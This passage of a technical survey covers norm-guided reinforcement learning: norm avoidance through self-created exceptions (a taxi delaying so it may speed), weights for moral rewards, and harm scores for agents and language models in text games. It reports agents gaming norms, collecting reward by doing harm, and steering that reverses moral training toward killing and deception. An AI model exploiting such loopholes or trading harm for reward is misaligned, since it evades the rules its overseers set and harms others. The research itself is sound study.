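| The same tram at a very busy stop | Wait for passengers, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The agent that maximizes reward alone is a weak baseline because in three of the six cases it breaks the norm, which the violation estimates of Neufeld's agents would already discourage. The agent from the taxi tests would have been a better baseline, since it puts avoiding violations first and so has the strongest reason to look for exceptions.

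These cases are also very small. The longest path through any of them has four states, and the outcome of every action is certain. Their structure comes from the same considerations as the definition, so a full score for Lex-O shows that the method implements the definition in these cases, but is little evidence of how it would handle loopholes that nobody had thought of. Alcaraz reports no test of the remedies on Taxi-B, where the problem first appeared.

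By the definitions, Lex would probably have removed the taxi's incentive to wait. A taxi that picked up its passenger in the evening would be responsible for the exception, so Lex would make it keep to the speed limit. But Lex would also forbid speeding by a taxi that had not delayed, because that taxi could have refused the passenger too.

### Using an exception in good faith

Alcaraz compares norm avoidance to adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown to be allowed outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. The owners' behaviour may look identical even though their reasons differ. A law against adopting a dog to get around the lockdown would also restrict people who sincerely wanted one. Alcaraz thinks designers can be stricter with artificial agents, which have no right to a dog and no insincere intentions to hide.

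Taxi-A contains an innocent version of the same behaviour. Taxis in service may stop on the road, and the taxi held back from a pickup while off duty. Few people would call this a loophole, because the rule is meant to let working taxis pick up customers.

Under Lex-O, an agent's goals can give it a good reason for what it did. The agent is excused if it earlier took the best action for reaching some goal, the action led to no avoidable violation, and the agent could reach the goal without using an exception of its own making. The energy agent that shared with its neighbours meets these conditions, so it may buy from the grid afterwards.

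An agent could satisfy this condition too easily. If giving away a trivial amount of energy counts as a goal, the agent can do so whenever it wants to buy, and the method doesn't distinguish giving out of generosity from giving in order to buy. The formula also doesn't tie the excuse to a particular norm, so once the agent meets the condition, the excuse covers every norm whose exception the agent caused. Alcaraz accepts that people may disagree about the sharing case and recommends Lex-C to those who think the agent shouldn't buy.

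Lex-C has the opposite problem with exceptions that are meant to free people from a rule entirely. If taxis may stop on the road so that customers don't have to walk, a taxi under Lex-C would still go to a distant parking space whenever it could reach its goal that way. A preference for compliance is sensible for a car on the pavement, because that exception only tolerates something that remains undesirable. Alcaraz doubts that a program can tell these two kinds of exception apart without more expert knowledge.

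The remedies need more knowledge than ordinary norm-guided training. All of them need separate signals for non-compliance and for exceptions, though π-NoCCHIO computes both when it evaluates a state. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of the agent's goals and the steps that reach them. A goal that the agent can reach three times must be listed as three goals. Such a list is easy to write for a car with one destination and much harder for a household robot, although Alcaraz suggests that algorithms for discovering subgoals could supply part of it. None of the methods needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action.

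The dissertation does not prove that the remedies prevent norm avoidance, and all its agents store their Q-values in tables. With neural networks, the agent would have to approximate up to five kinds of estimate, and strict ranking would magnify the errors in each. The responsibility test is also applied to one agent at a time, so two trams could delay each other and then both speed, because neither caused its own delay.

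## Choosing reward weights that make ethical behaviour optimal

Alcaraz's agents keep separate estimates for violations and task reward and rank them at every decision. Standard learning algorithms maximize a single number, so they can't do this. But a designer can get the same effect from them by adding a moral reward with a large enough weight to the task reward. Since 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez, Rodriguez-Aguilar and their colleagues, most of them in Barcelona, have worked on calculating this weight instead of finding it by trial and error.

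### Penalties for violations and rewards for good acts

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start from a moral value such as civility. They define it as a set of norms plus a function that scores actions between −1 and 1 according to how far they promote the value. The moral reward is the sum of two parts:

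$$R_v(s,a)=R_N(s,a)+R_E(s,a)$$

R_N is −1 for each norm the action breaks, whether the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. R_E is the action's score if that score is positive and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets no penalty for an action that is bad but permitted.

R_E is included to account for supererogatory acts, which are good but not obligatory, such as charity. Neufeld's violation signal gives these acts 0, the same as any other permitted act.

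A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much R_E as any policy can. An "ethical-optimal" policy earns the most task reward among the ethical ones. Under this definition, an agent that obeys every norm but passes up one chance to do good is not ethical, so charity is in effect compulsory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition seems too restrictive, but say they need it for their guarantee. The definition also allows the reward loops seen with earlier bonuses. If an agent could empty a bin and refill it for another reward, the "ethical" policy would be to keep doing so.

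### Finding the smallest weight

Suppose a bottle is lying beside the gravel path in the park. The moral reward is −1 for crossing the flower bed and 1 for carrying the bottle to a bin, which takes 6 extra steps. With γ = 1, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Total at w = 3 | Total at w = 5 | Total at w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the flowers | 16 | −1 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
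| Walk on the gravel | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Walk on the gravel and use the bin | 6 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The gravel becomes better than the flowers when w exceeds 4, as before. Using the bin becomes better than leaving the bottle when w exceeds 6. At exactly 6 the two policies tie and the agent might leave the bottle, so the weight has to be larger than 6. In general, the condition is:

$$w > \frac{V' - V^*}{M^* - M'}$$

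V* and M* are the task and moral values of the ethical-optimal policy, and V′ and M′ are those of its closest competitor.

The weight must be high enough for the most ethical policy to beat every other policy, not only the one with the next-highest moral value. Suppose the bin is closer and adds only 2 steps, so that using it has a task value of 10. Comparing this policy with the plain gravel walk gives a threshold of 2. But at w = 2.5, crossing the flowers is worth 13.5, using the bin 12.5 and the gravel walk 12, so the agent tramples the flowers. The gravel walk is no longer the best policy at any weight, so using the bin must be compared with crossing the flowers, which gives a threshold of (16 − 10)/(1 + 1) = 3.

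The method therefore begins by discarding policies that are not the best at any positive weight. The remaining policies form the convex hull, and on a graph of task value against moral value they are the corners of the outer boundary. Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, finds them without listing every policy. The designer then compares the policy with the highest moral value on the hull with the next one, and solves for the weight w above which the first is better. If the agent can start in several states, w has to be large enough for all of them.

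### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small grid where two agents travel to their destinations. The learning agent finds garbage blocking its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which hurts the other agent if that agent is standing there, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The other agent follows a fixed rule and has a 50% chance of standing still at the start. The learning agent receives 20 at its goal and −1 for every other step. Its moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent with garbage and 1 for using the bin. Throwing the garbage where nobody is standing is permitted and earns a moral reward of 0.

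The convex hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The threshold is (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7, and the researchers chose a weight of 7.1. An agent that maximized task reward with a limit of zero hits would probably have learned the regimented policy, since such a limit gives no incentive to use the bin.

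The values are small because the discount factor is 0.7. They match an agent that takes three penalized steps before reaching the goal under the unethical policy and five under the ethical one. The regimented policy's values match an even chance of four or five steps, with the garbage ending up in the bin only half the time. The reward for using the bin arrives four steps after the start, so it is discounted to 0.7⁴ = 0.24. Without discounting, the same behaviour would require a weight of only about 1.3, so a designer who changes the discount factor has to recalculate the weight.

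A Q-learning agent trained for 5,000 episodes in this environment learned the ethical policy, and its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The description of this run gives the weight as 0.71 and the final moral value as 2.4, but the calculated values are 7.1 and 0.24. Both figures would match the calculation if the run used moral rewards of 10 instead of 1. With the rewards as defined, the unethical policy would be optimal at a weight of 0.71.

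The run illustrates the theorem but hardly tests it, because tabular Q-learning is already known to find the best policy in a small environment if it explores enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem states that in any finite environment where an ethical policy exists, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. The proof compares the ethical-optimal policy with an unethical one that earns more task reward. Above some threshold weight, the ethical-optimal policy's moral advantage outweighs its disadvantage in task reward. A finite environment has a finite number of fixed policies to compare, so there is a highest threshold, and any weight above it works.

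*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) presents a formal guarantee. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) extends the approach to several agents learning at once. In its version of a resource-gathering game, agents learned to compensate for inequalities between them.

The assumption that an ethical policy exists is a strong one, because a single policy has to break no norms and also do the most good. Suppose a robot can reach an injured person only by trespassing. No policy meets both conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the rescue earns a reward of 1 and the trespass a penalty of 1, the moral reward is 0 whether the robot helps or not, and its choice depends only on the task reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also exclude contradictory norms. They argue, following Stuart Russell,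 that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that decides wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That argument doesn't apply to the trespassing robot, since most people would know what it should do.

The weight may also need to be very large. Suppose an act earns one point now but leads to a violation 20 steps later. At γ = 0.7, the agent discounts the penalty for the violation to 0.0008 of its full value, so the weight has to exceed 1,250 to deter the act.

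Calculating the hull requires a model of the environment, and the calculation also produces the ethical policy. A designer who controls the agent could therefore install this policy and skip training. The weight is more useful when somebody else builds the agent. For example, a regulator could use it to set fines for delivery robots without knowing how each company trains them.

### Ranking several values

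Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, apply the method to several moral values in a fixed order of importance. They treat the agent's own task as one of these values, "achievement", which can rank anywhere except first. The ethical policy is the one that strict lexicographic selection would choose, without the tolerance that Alcaraz allows.

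They prove that in a finite environment a weighted sum can reproduce any such ranking. With two values, a large enough weight on the more important one is sufficient. With more, the designer can combine the two least important values into a single reward this way, then find a weight for the next value up, and so on. In practice, the algorithm calculates the hull, picks the policy ranked first, and uses linear programming to find small weights that make this policy optimal.

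In the paper's test, a car drives past pedestrians who choose their route partly at random. Its achievement reward is 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Hitting a pedestrian reduces its safety reward by 10, and driving over a bumpy area reduces its comfort reward by 10. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. The hull contains 14 policies. The policy that maximizes achievement alone scores 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy scores 6 for achievement and 0 for the other two because it avoids all pedestrians and bumpy areas. A Q-learning agent learned this policy.

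The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. As with the ranked restraining bolts, the highest-ranked value, here safety, had the smallest weight.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) presents this approach. It reports that the car's ethical behaviour depends on how the values are ranked. The same moral rewards can therefore produce different "ethical" behaviour if the ranking changes.

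The main practical obstacle is computing time. On artificial grids with seven cells along each dimension, the 2023 version took 49 seconds for five values, about 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Calculating the hull took almost all of this time.

### Three designs and their moral standards

Knoks and Slavkovik ask when it makes sense to call a learning agent's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, a branch of philosophy that studies what morality has in common with other systems of standards, such as law and self-interest. In their view, the task reward represents the agent's self-interest, and morality needs its own reward function. An action is then good if its moral reward is positive, and right if it belongs to a policy that maximizes the moral reward. They apply this test to three designs.

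Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's 2016 paper includes an example called Cake or Death, in which the agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 in one possible state, and killing earns 3 in the other. The agent can act immediately or first ask a companion, whose answer reveals the state. If both states are equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then baking immediately earns 0.5 on average, killing immediately 1.5, and asking first 2. Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent finds the sensible policy of asking.

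Knoks and Slavkovik credit this design with having a separate moral reward. But they point out that the sensible policy includes killing three people if the companion's answer favours it, and that this is right by the design's own standard. They add that the agent's only goal is to act morally, so the example leaves out the conflict between morality and a task.

The best reply is that the example is about uncertainty, and the state in which killing is right may only be a possibility that the agent hasn't ruled out. Knoks and Slavkovik also consider this interpretation. The rewards are harder to defend. If the agent couldn't ask, it would kill, simply because the reward for killing when killing is right is larger than the reward for baking when baking is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that a moral theory's influence should depend on its credibility,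 not the scale of its rewards. With equal rewards, the agent would bake as soon as it thought baking even slightly more likely to be right.

Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent switches between a reward-seeking policy and a constrained one. Its inferred reward combines a penalty for eating ghosts with values for dots, wins and losses, so it has no separate moral reward. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral.

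A defender can answer that observers can judge the agent by counting the ghosts it eats, without needing its reward function. The mixture also makes little difference in this game. Ignoring discounting, all 97 dots, a win and the avoidance of a loss add about 0.56 to the inferred reward, while eating one ghost subtracts 0.97, so nothing the constrained policy could gain would make up for eating a ghost. Other demonstrations could produce a mixture in which points outweigh the norm, so the objection still applies to the general method. Glazier and colleagues' approach avoids the objection by keeping the known task reward separate from the penalties it infers.

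Knoks and Slavkovik find the ordered rewards of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues the closest to philosophical thinking, because several moral rewards can represent different kinds of moral reason. They object that the order never changes. Someone should save a drowning child even if it means breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner. But if a child's welfare always ranks above promises, a very important promise has to be broken whenever that would benefit a child even slightly. Most philosophers think the importance of such reasons depends on the situation.

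To change the ranking, a designer only has to repeat the last two steps, because the hull already contains a best policy for every ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that people often rank the principles of bioethics differently for different applications. Changing the ranking helps when a hospital and a taxi company need different ones, but not when one agent faces both kinds of situation on the same day.

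For that case, the designer could make the rewards depend on context, for example by removing the penalty for missing dinner while a child is drowning. But this removes the promise from the calculation. Knoks and Slavkovik stress that an outweighed promise still matters, since it explains why an apology to the friend is appropriate.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as a moral value. If achievement ranks above comfort, for instance, the agent learns to sacrifice a moral value for its own task. This is easier to fix, because the designer can always rank achievement last, as in the car experiment. They agree that the agent would then be choosing the most rational of the moral policies.

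### Who sets the moral reward

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues address how to make an agent follow a moral theory, but not which theory to give it. Their guarantee is therefore only as good as the moral reward the designer supplies. If the designer used the reward from the "death" state in Cake or Death, the same calculation would produce a weight that guarantees killing.

In the civility game, the researchers decided that littering is acceptable if it hurts nobody, and they made the reward for using the bin as large as the penalty for hitting someone. They don't want to learn such judgements only from people's behaviour, but when rewards are hand-written, whoever writes them makes the judgements.

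Users could also choose the weights themselves. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) gives each user a "moral profile", a list of weights that determines which policy is best for that person. This works well for values on which people may reasonably differ, but less well for rules that protect others, since a driver shouldn't be able to lower the weight on pedestrians' safety.

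Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend keeping several objectives to accommodate conflicting values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues merge the rewards before the agent learns, but the hull shows many of the trade-offs beforehand. A public authority could compare the safety, comfort and achievement scores of the car's 14 policies and choose one without judging what a weight of 0.55 means.

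### When the agent learns imperfectly

The theorem applies to optimal policies, and an agent may fail to learn one. The smallest possible weight leaves little room for error. At a weight of 7.1 in the civility game, the ethical policy has a value of 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282, so an error of about half a percent could make the agent choose the regimented policy. The unethical policy has a value of only 1.12, so a small error could make the agent skip some good deeds but wouldn't make it hit anyone.

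A larger weight gives more protection. Suppose the total value of the learned policy is within g of the best possible total. If w_min is the smallest sufficient weight, the moral value that the agent loses is at most:

$$M^* - M \le \frac{g}{w - w_{\min}}$$

With g = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 at a weight of 7.1 and 0.001 at a weight of 17. But raising the weight also multiplies any error in the agent's moral estimates, so g usually grows.

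This bound still holds when a neural network replaces the table, but it is hard to use because g can't be calculated without the best possible total, which nobody knows. Peschl and colleagues trained their agents on weighted rewards with PPO, a neural-network method, and had to judge the results by counting rescues and broken vases. Even a table doesn't ensure that an agent will learn well in a limited time, as the avoidable violations by Neufeld's benevolent Pac-Man showed.

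In a large environment, the designer would also have to estimate the weight, because calculating the hull would take too long. If the estimate is too low, further training can make the agent's behaviour worse. In the civility game, for example, an agent that learns perfectly with a weight of 4 throws the garbage at the other agent.

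## Reward against harm in text adventure games

In the civility game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues could write the moral reward by hand because the agent had only one thing to throw and one person to hit. A text adventure offers far more ways to do wrong. The player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "open window" and reads what happens next. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a game of average difficulty has about 10¹⁴ possible commands at each step. Some of these commands are thefts, lies or cruel acts. No feature counts them the way Pac-Man's features count eaten ghosts, so the agent has to recognize them from the wording.

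Text adventure games often reward wrongdoing. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined expert solutions to 25 games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene but none for helping an old man in another.

### Labelling the harms in 25 games

Hendrycks and colleagues turned these games into a benchmark called Jiminy Cricket. Infocom published the games in the 1980s, and their source code had recently resurfaced. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of it and labeling every line that produces a morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person rates 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. A failed attempt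 rates one lower than the act itself, with a minimum of 1.

An act counts as bad if anything about it is bad, even if the circumstances would justify it. Breaking into a house therefore gets the same label whether the player wants to rob the owner or rescue him.

Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenes agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree 95% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also showed crowdworkers 210 labelled situations, each with the preceding 15 turns. The workers considered 81% of the situations morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. They also disagreed among themselves. The annotators therefore applied one scheme consistently, but a difference of a few tenths of a degree between two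 agents may not mean much to other people.

### Penalizing commands that a judge calls immoral

The baseline agent, CALM, combines a language model with Q-learning. The language model, a version of GPT-2 trained on human playthroughs of other text games, proposes commands that fit the situation. The agent then estimates a Q-value for each command and samples one with probability proportional to e^Q.

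Hendrycks and colleagues added a judge, which is a second language model (RoBERTa) that had learned from short everyday scenarios labelled as right or wrong. It reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and returns a score f for how immoral it is. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the agent lowers the command's Q-value:

$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)>\tau]$$

Here c is the recent text of the game, the bracket is 1 if the judge flags the command and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the penalty, not the discount factor. The researchers set γ to 10, which nearly bans flagged commands by making each one about 22,000 times less likely than an unflagged command with the same Q-value. But if the judge flags every proposed command, they all lose 10 and the agent chooses as if there were no judge.

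Changing the agent's choices directly in this way is called policy shaping. For comparison, the researchers also tried reward shaping, which took 0.5 off the reward for each flagged command, and they ran both methods with the games' true labels in place of the judge. Each agent trained for up to 15,000 steps from each of five starting points in every game, spread from the opening to 80% of the way through. The harm score adds up the degrees of all harm to others in an episode of at most 100 commands:

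| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| CALM's commands, random Q-values | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| CALM with reward shaping by the judge | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| CALM with policy shaping by the judge | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| CALM with reward shaping by the true labels | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| CALM with policy shaping by the true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

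Policy shaping by the judge reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives a 64% reduction in 23 games, but its results show 39% in 22. CALM's harm is about 65% higher than the shaped agent's, which may explain the mistake. Half of the improvement came from two games, *Starcross*, where harm fell from 10.76 to 1.47, and *Moonmist*, where it fell from 9.31 to 2.70. Average harm in the other 23 games fell by about a quarter.

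Reward shaping did worse, but the comparison is uneven. Under reward shaping, an immoral act that earns more than half a point still brings a net gain, whereas a penalty of 10 on the Q-value rules out nearly every act the judge flags. An advantage of reward shaping is that the penalty comes after the act, so it can reflect the consequences.

The table also suggests why the agent could avoid so much harm without losing points. An agent with random Q-values, which wasn't seeking reward, did 88% as much harm as CALM. Most of the harm therefore came from the kinds of commands that GPT-2 proposes, and very little of it earned points. The agents also earned under 4% of the points, so they never got far enough to face the harder choices between points and harm. Expert walkthroughs, which run from the opening to the end, accumulate a harm score of 22.76 even though they avoid most unnecessary harm.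 An agent good enough to finish these games would probably lose many more points by avoiding all harm.

### Training the command generator instead

If most of the harm comes from the proposed commands, a designer can try to improve the proposals. Ammanabrolu and colleagues did this in an agent called GALAD, using Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Delphi is too slow to run at every step of a game, so they used it once, to weight the training examples for a much smaller command generator. An example to which Delphi assigned a 90% probability of being bad got a tenth of the weight of one it rated certainly acceptable. Q-learning then used only the game's points as its reward.

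Ammanabrolu and colleagues reran CALM and the policy-shaped agent for comparison, using a harm score that ignores severity, so the numbers don't match those in the table above. GALAD's harm score was 1.26, against 1.48 for the policy-shaped agent and 2.35 for CALM. GALAD also completed slightly more of the game, 3.8% compared with 3.4% for the policy-shaped agent and 3.5% for CALM. The 25% reduction they report relative to the policy-shaped agent is in harm per percentage point of the game completed, while harm itself fell by 15%.

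One of their variants weakens the case for Delphi. When they reversed its judgments, so that the generator learned to propose commands that Delphi judged bad, the harm score was 2.20, slightly lower than that of plain CALM, which had no moral training. The reversed agent had learned from an additional set of playthroughs, so its score may reflect the choice of examples as well as Delphi's judgments of them.

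### Points and violations in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. The agent chooses from a short list of actions, so it doesn't have to invent commands. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a given choice in a scene always leads to the same next scene, so the next scene's labels can serve as labels for the choice.

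*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of labels. The first covers thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, stealing, spying, manipulation and deception. The second, disutility, counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off. The third, power, adds up the player's physical impact, money, social influence and effect on people's well-being. Unlike Jiminy Cricket's labels, these don't grade violations by severity, so a scene with a white lie, which counts as deception, adds as much to the violation total as a scene with a killing.

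They trained and tested agents on ten of the games, chosen to cover many kinds of violation. The reward-seeking agent trained with Q-learning for 50,000 steps per game. A second agent trained with an "artificial conscience" that lowered the Q-values of harmful choices, much as the judge did in Jiminy Cricket. They also had a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, make the choices, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to be kind and honest. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4, a stronger model, for this.

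| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random play = 100) | Power (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 with ethical instructions | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

The agent that learned to earn points committed 62% more violations than random play. Adding the conscience eliminated about nine-tenths of that increase and lowered the score by only two points, so the trade-off was mild for this agent. Llama 2 scored about the same as random play and had probably not learned to pursue the points, which may explain why it looks well behaved.

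The violation score is a total for the whole playthrough, so an agent that reaches more scenes can have a higher score without behaving worse in any of them. The results also varied greatly between games. The reward-seeking agent averaged 162 for killing, with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games.

### Steering an agent after training

A conscience built in during training can't easily be changed afterwards. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore left the reward-seeking agent as it was and adjusted its choices during play. They trained a classifier for each kind of violation, which reads the scene and a possible choice and estimates whether the choice involves that violation. The agent then mixes two sets of probabilities:

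$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

P_RL comes from the Q-values, and P_classifier is higher for choices without the violation. The agent follows only the Q-values at α = 0 and only the classifier at α = 1.

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
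| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering leads to more ethical behaviour than training with a conscience. At α = 0.5, the steered agent does commit fewer violations, but it keeps only about a fifth of the points that the reward-seeking agent gained over random play, while the agent with a conscience keeps nearly nine-tenths. At α = 0.2, both methods have a violation score of 106, and the agent with a conscience earns 44% more points.

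The mixing formula probably explains much of this loss. Suppose the Q-values give a 90% probability to killing a guard and 10% to sparing him, while the classifier gives 95% to sparing him. At α = 0.5, the agent still kills the guard 47.5% of the time. In the next scene, the agent chooses between two harmless roads, and the Q-values give the better one 90%. The classifier gives each road 50%, so the agent now takes the worse road 30% of the time instead of 10%. Steering thus makes good choices less likely in harmless scenes and still permits many violations in the others. A rule that intervened only when the classifier flagged something would avoid the first problem. In Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues found that such a threshold worked better than a penalty proportional to the judge's score, as the agent did less harm and scored more points.

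Steering is more useful against a single kind of violation. Each agent was steered away from only one kind, and the totals above are averages over agents with different targets. At α = 0.5, the agent steered away from deception had a deception score of 79, compared with 98 for the agent with a conscience. The agent steered away from killing scored 101 for killing at the same setting, no real improvement on the 102 for the agent with a conscience, and its score fell to 50 only at α = 1. The physical harm results are unclear because one table gives 85 at α = 0.5 and another gives 104, although the results for neighbouring settings support the lower figure.

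Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method in reverse, steering agents with a conscience towards violations. At α = 0.8, the agents' scores for killing and deception rose to about 163 and 162. Anyone who can adjust an agent's choices can therefore undo its moral training without retraining it. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) used policy shaping in the Jiminy Cricket games for another purpose, to give agents personality traits such as openness.

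On a different MACHIAVELLI game, an oversight method from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% while keeping 76% of the reward.

### What the judges misread

The judge in Jiminy Cricket scores only the text of a command, so it gives "I take bag" the same score in a stranger's kitchen, where it is theft, as in the player's own, where it is harmless. It also can't account for unstated consequences, such as a lever dropping someone into a pit. Hendrycks and colleagues compared its scores with the games' labels and found that it rated a random immoral command above a random harmless one 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They used the labels to set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of harmless commands. Policy shaping with this judge reduced harm about two-fifths as much as policy shaping with the true labels.

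Delphi and the MACHIAVELLI classifiers also take the situation as input, which helps in the bag example. But the labels in MACHIAVELLI describe the scene that follows a choice, so the classifiers must still predict the consequences from the wording.

The classifiers' main weakness is false alarms. On average they catch 90% of violations and label 89% of all choices correctly. But violations are rare, so even a small error rate among harmless choices produces more false alarms than correct ones. The accuracy figures that Mujtaba and colleagues report imply that about one in nine choices flagged for killing involves a killing, and one in 75 flagged for unfairness is unfair. For physical harm, which is more common, it is nearly one in two. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed violations, which is reasonable if caution does little harm. In these games it lowers the agent's score,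 because each false alarm pushes the agent away from a harmless choice it had reason to make.

### Recent language models in the same games

Recent language models can play the Infocom games without any training on them. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, gave each model 500 steps per game, with the full history of the game in view and the option to return to any earlier point. Each model played once without hints and once with Infocom's official hint booklets. Progress is the share of essential puzzles and milestones completed, a different measure from the points in Jiminy Cricket. Harm is again the sum of the degrees of harmful acts, averaged over the 25 games:

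| Model | Harm, no hints | Harm, with hints | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 25.6 | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.4 | 7.0 | 4.8% | 7.7% |

These models' harm scores are much higher than CALM's 3.13, but they played five times as many steps. GPT-5's score without hints is about 3.4 per 100 steps. CALM's was 3.5 per episode of up to 100 commands when it started from the opening. This suggests that GPT-5 was about as harmful per step as a 2021 agent with no moral training, although GPT-5 got much further in the games. The comparison is rough because some episodes may have ended early and the two teams may treat harm to the player differently.

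Agents also keep doing harm after their progress stalls. When Phan and colleagues extended the games to 800 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress without hints rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. CALM had likewise earned most of its points early while doing harm at a steady rate throughout.

With hints, Grok 4 and o3 both completed about 60% of the milestones, but Grok 4 did nearly twice as much harm. The games therefore let models make similar progress in quite different ways, though each model was run only once per setting, so it's unclear how much of the gap was due to chance.

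### Does harm in fiction show a disposition to harm?

Some researchers treat these scores as evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* presents a dashboard whose risk index for leading models includes both MACHIAVELLI and harm in TextQuests. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average across the whole index.

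A high harm score does not necessarily mean that a player is dangerous, because people who play these games well also do a lot of harm in them. An expert's complete walkthrough has a harm score of 22.76, which is higher than GPT-5's. The story sometimes requires a theft or a killing, which is labeled as harm even if it was justified. TextQuests also instructs the model to act as a game player whose goal is to finish the game. If the model attacks a character to see what happens and then returns to an earlier point, nobody in the story ends up hurt, but the attack still counts as harm.

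CALM and the trained agents in MACHIAVELLI each learned a policy for one game from that game's points, so their harm scores mostly reflect what the game rewards and which commands or choices it offers. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that later agents would train on many such games and carry harmful habits into other work. Testing this would require training an agent on the games and then measuring its behaviour outside them, which none of these experiments did.

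The harm score alone can't show whether a language model would behave the same way outside the game or is playing a role that it would drop in a real task. Subtracting the harm that a careful walkthrough needs to reach the same milestone would at least isolate the harm that the model caused unnecessarily. A designer could also repeat the game with an instruction to avoid hurting anyone. In MACHIAVELLI, such an instruction lowered Llama 2's violation score only from 104 to 97, but the model barely played better than chance and may not have understood which choices were harmful.

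## Training language models to be helpful within a limit on harm

The language models in TextQuests had no training on the games, so any restraint they showed came from earlier training. Developers usually train a chat model on people's judgments of its responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, each action adds a token, and the policy is the model. Conversations have no built-in reward, so developers must first build something that supplies one.

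### Learning a reward from comparisons

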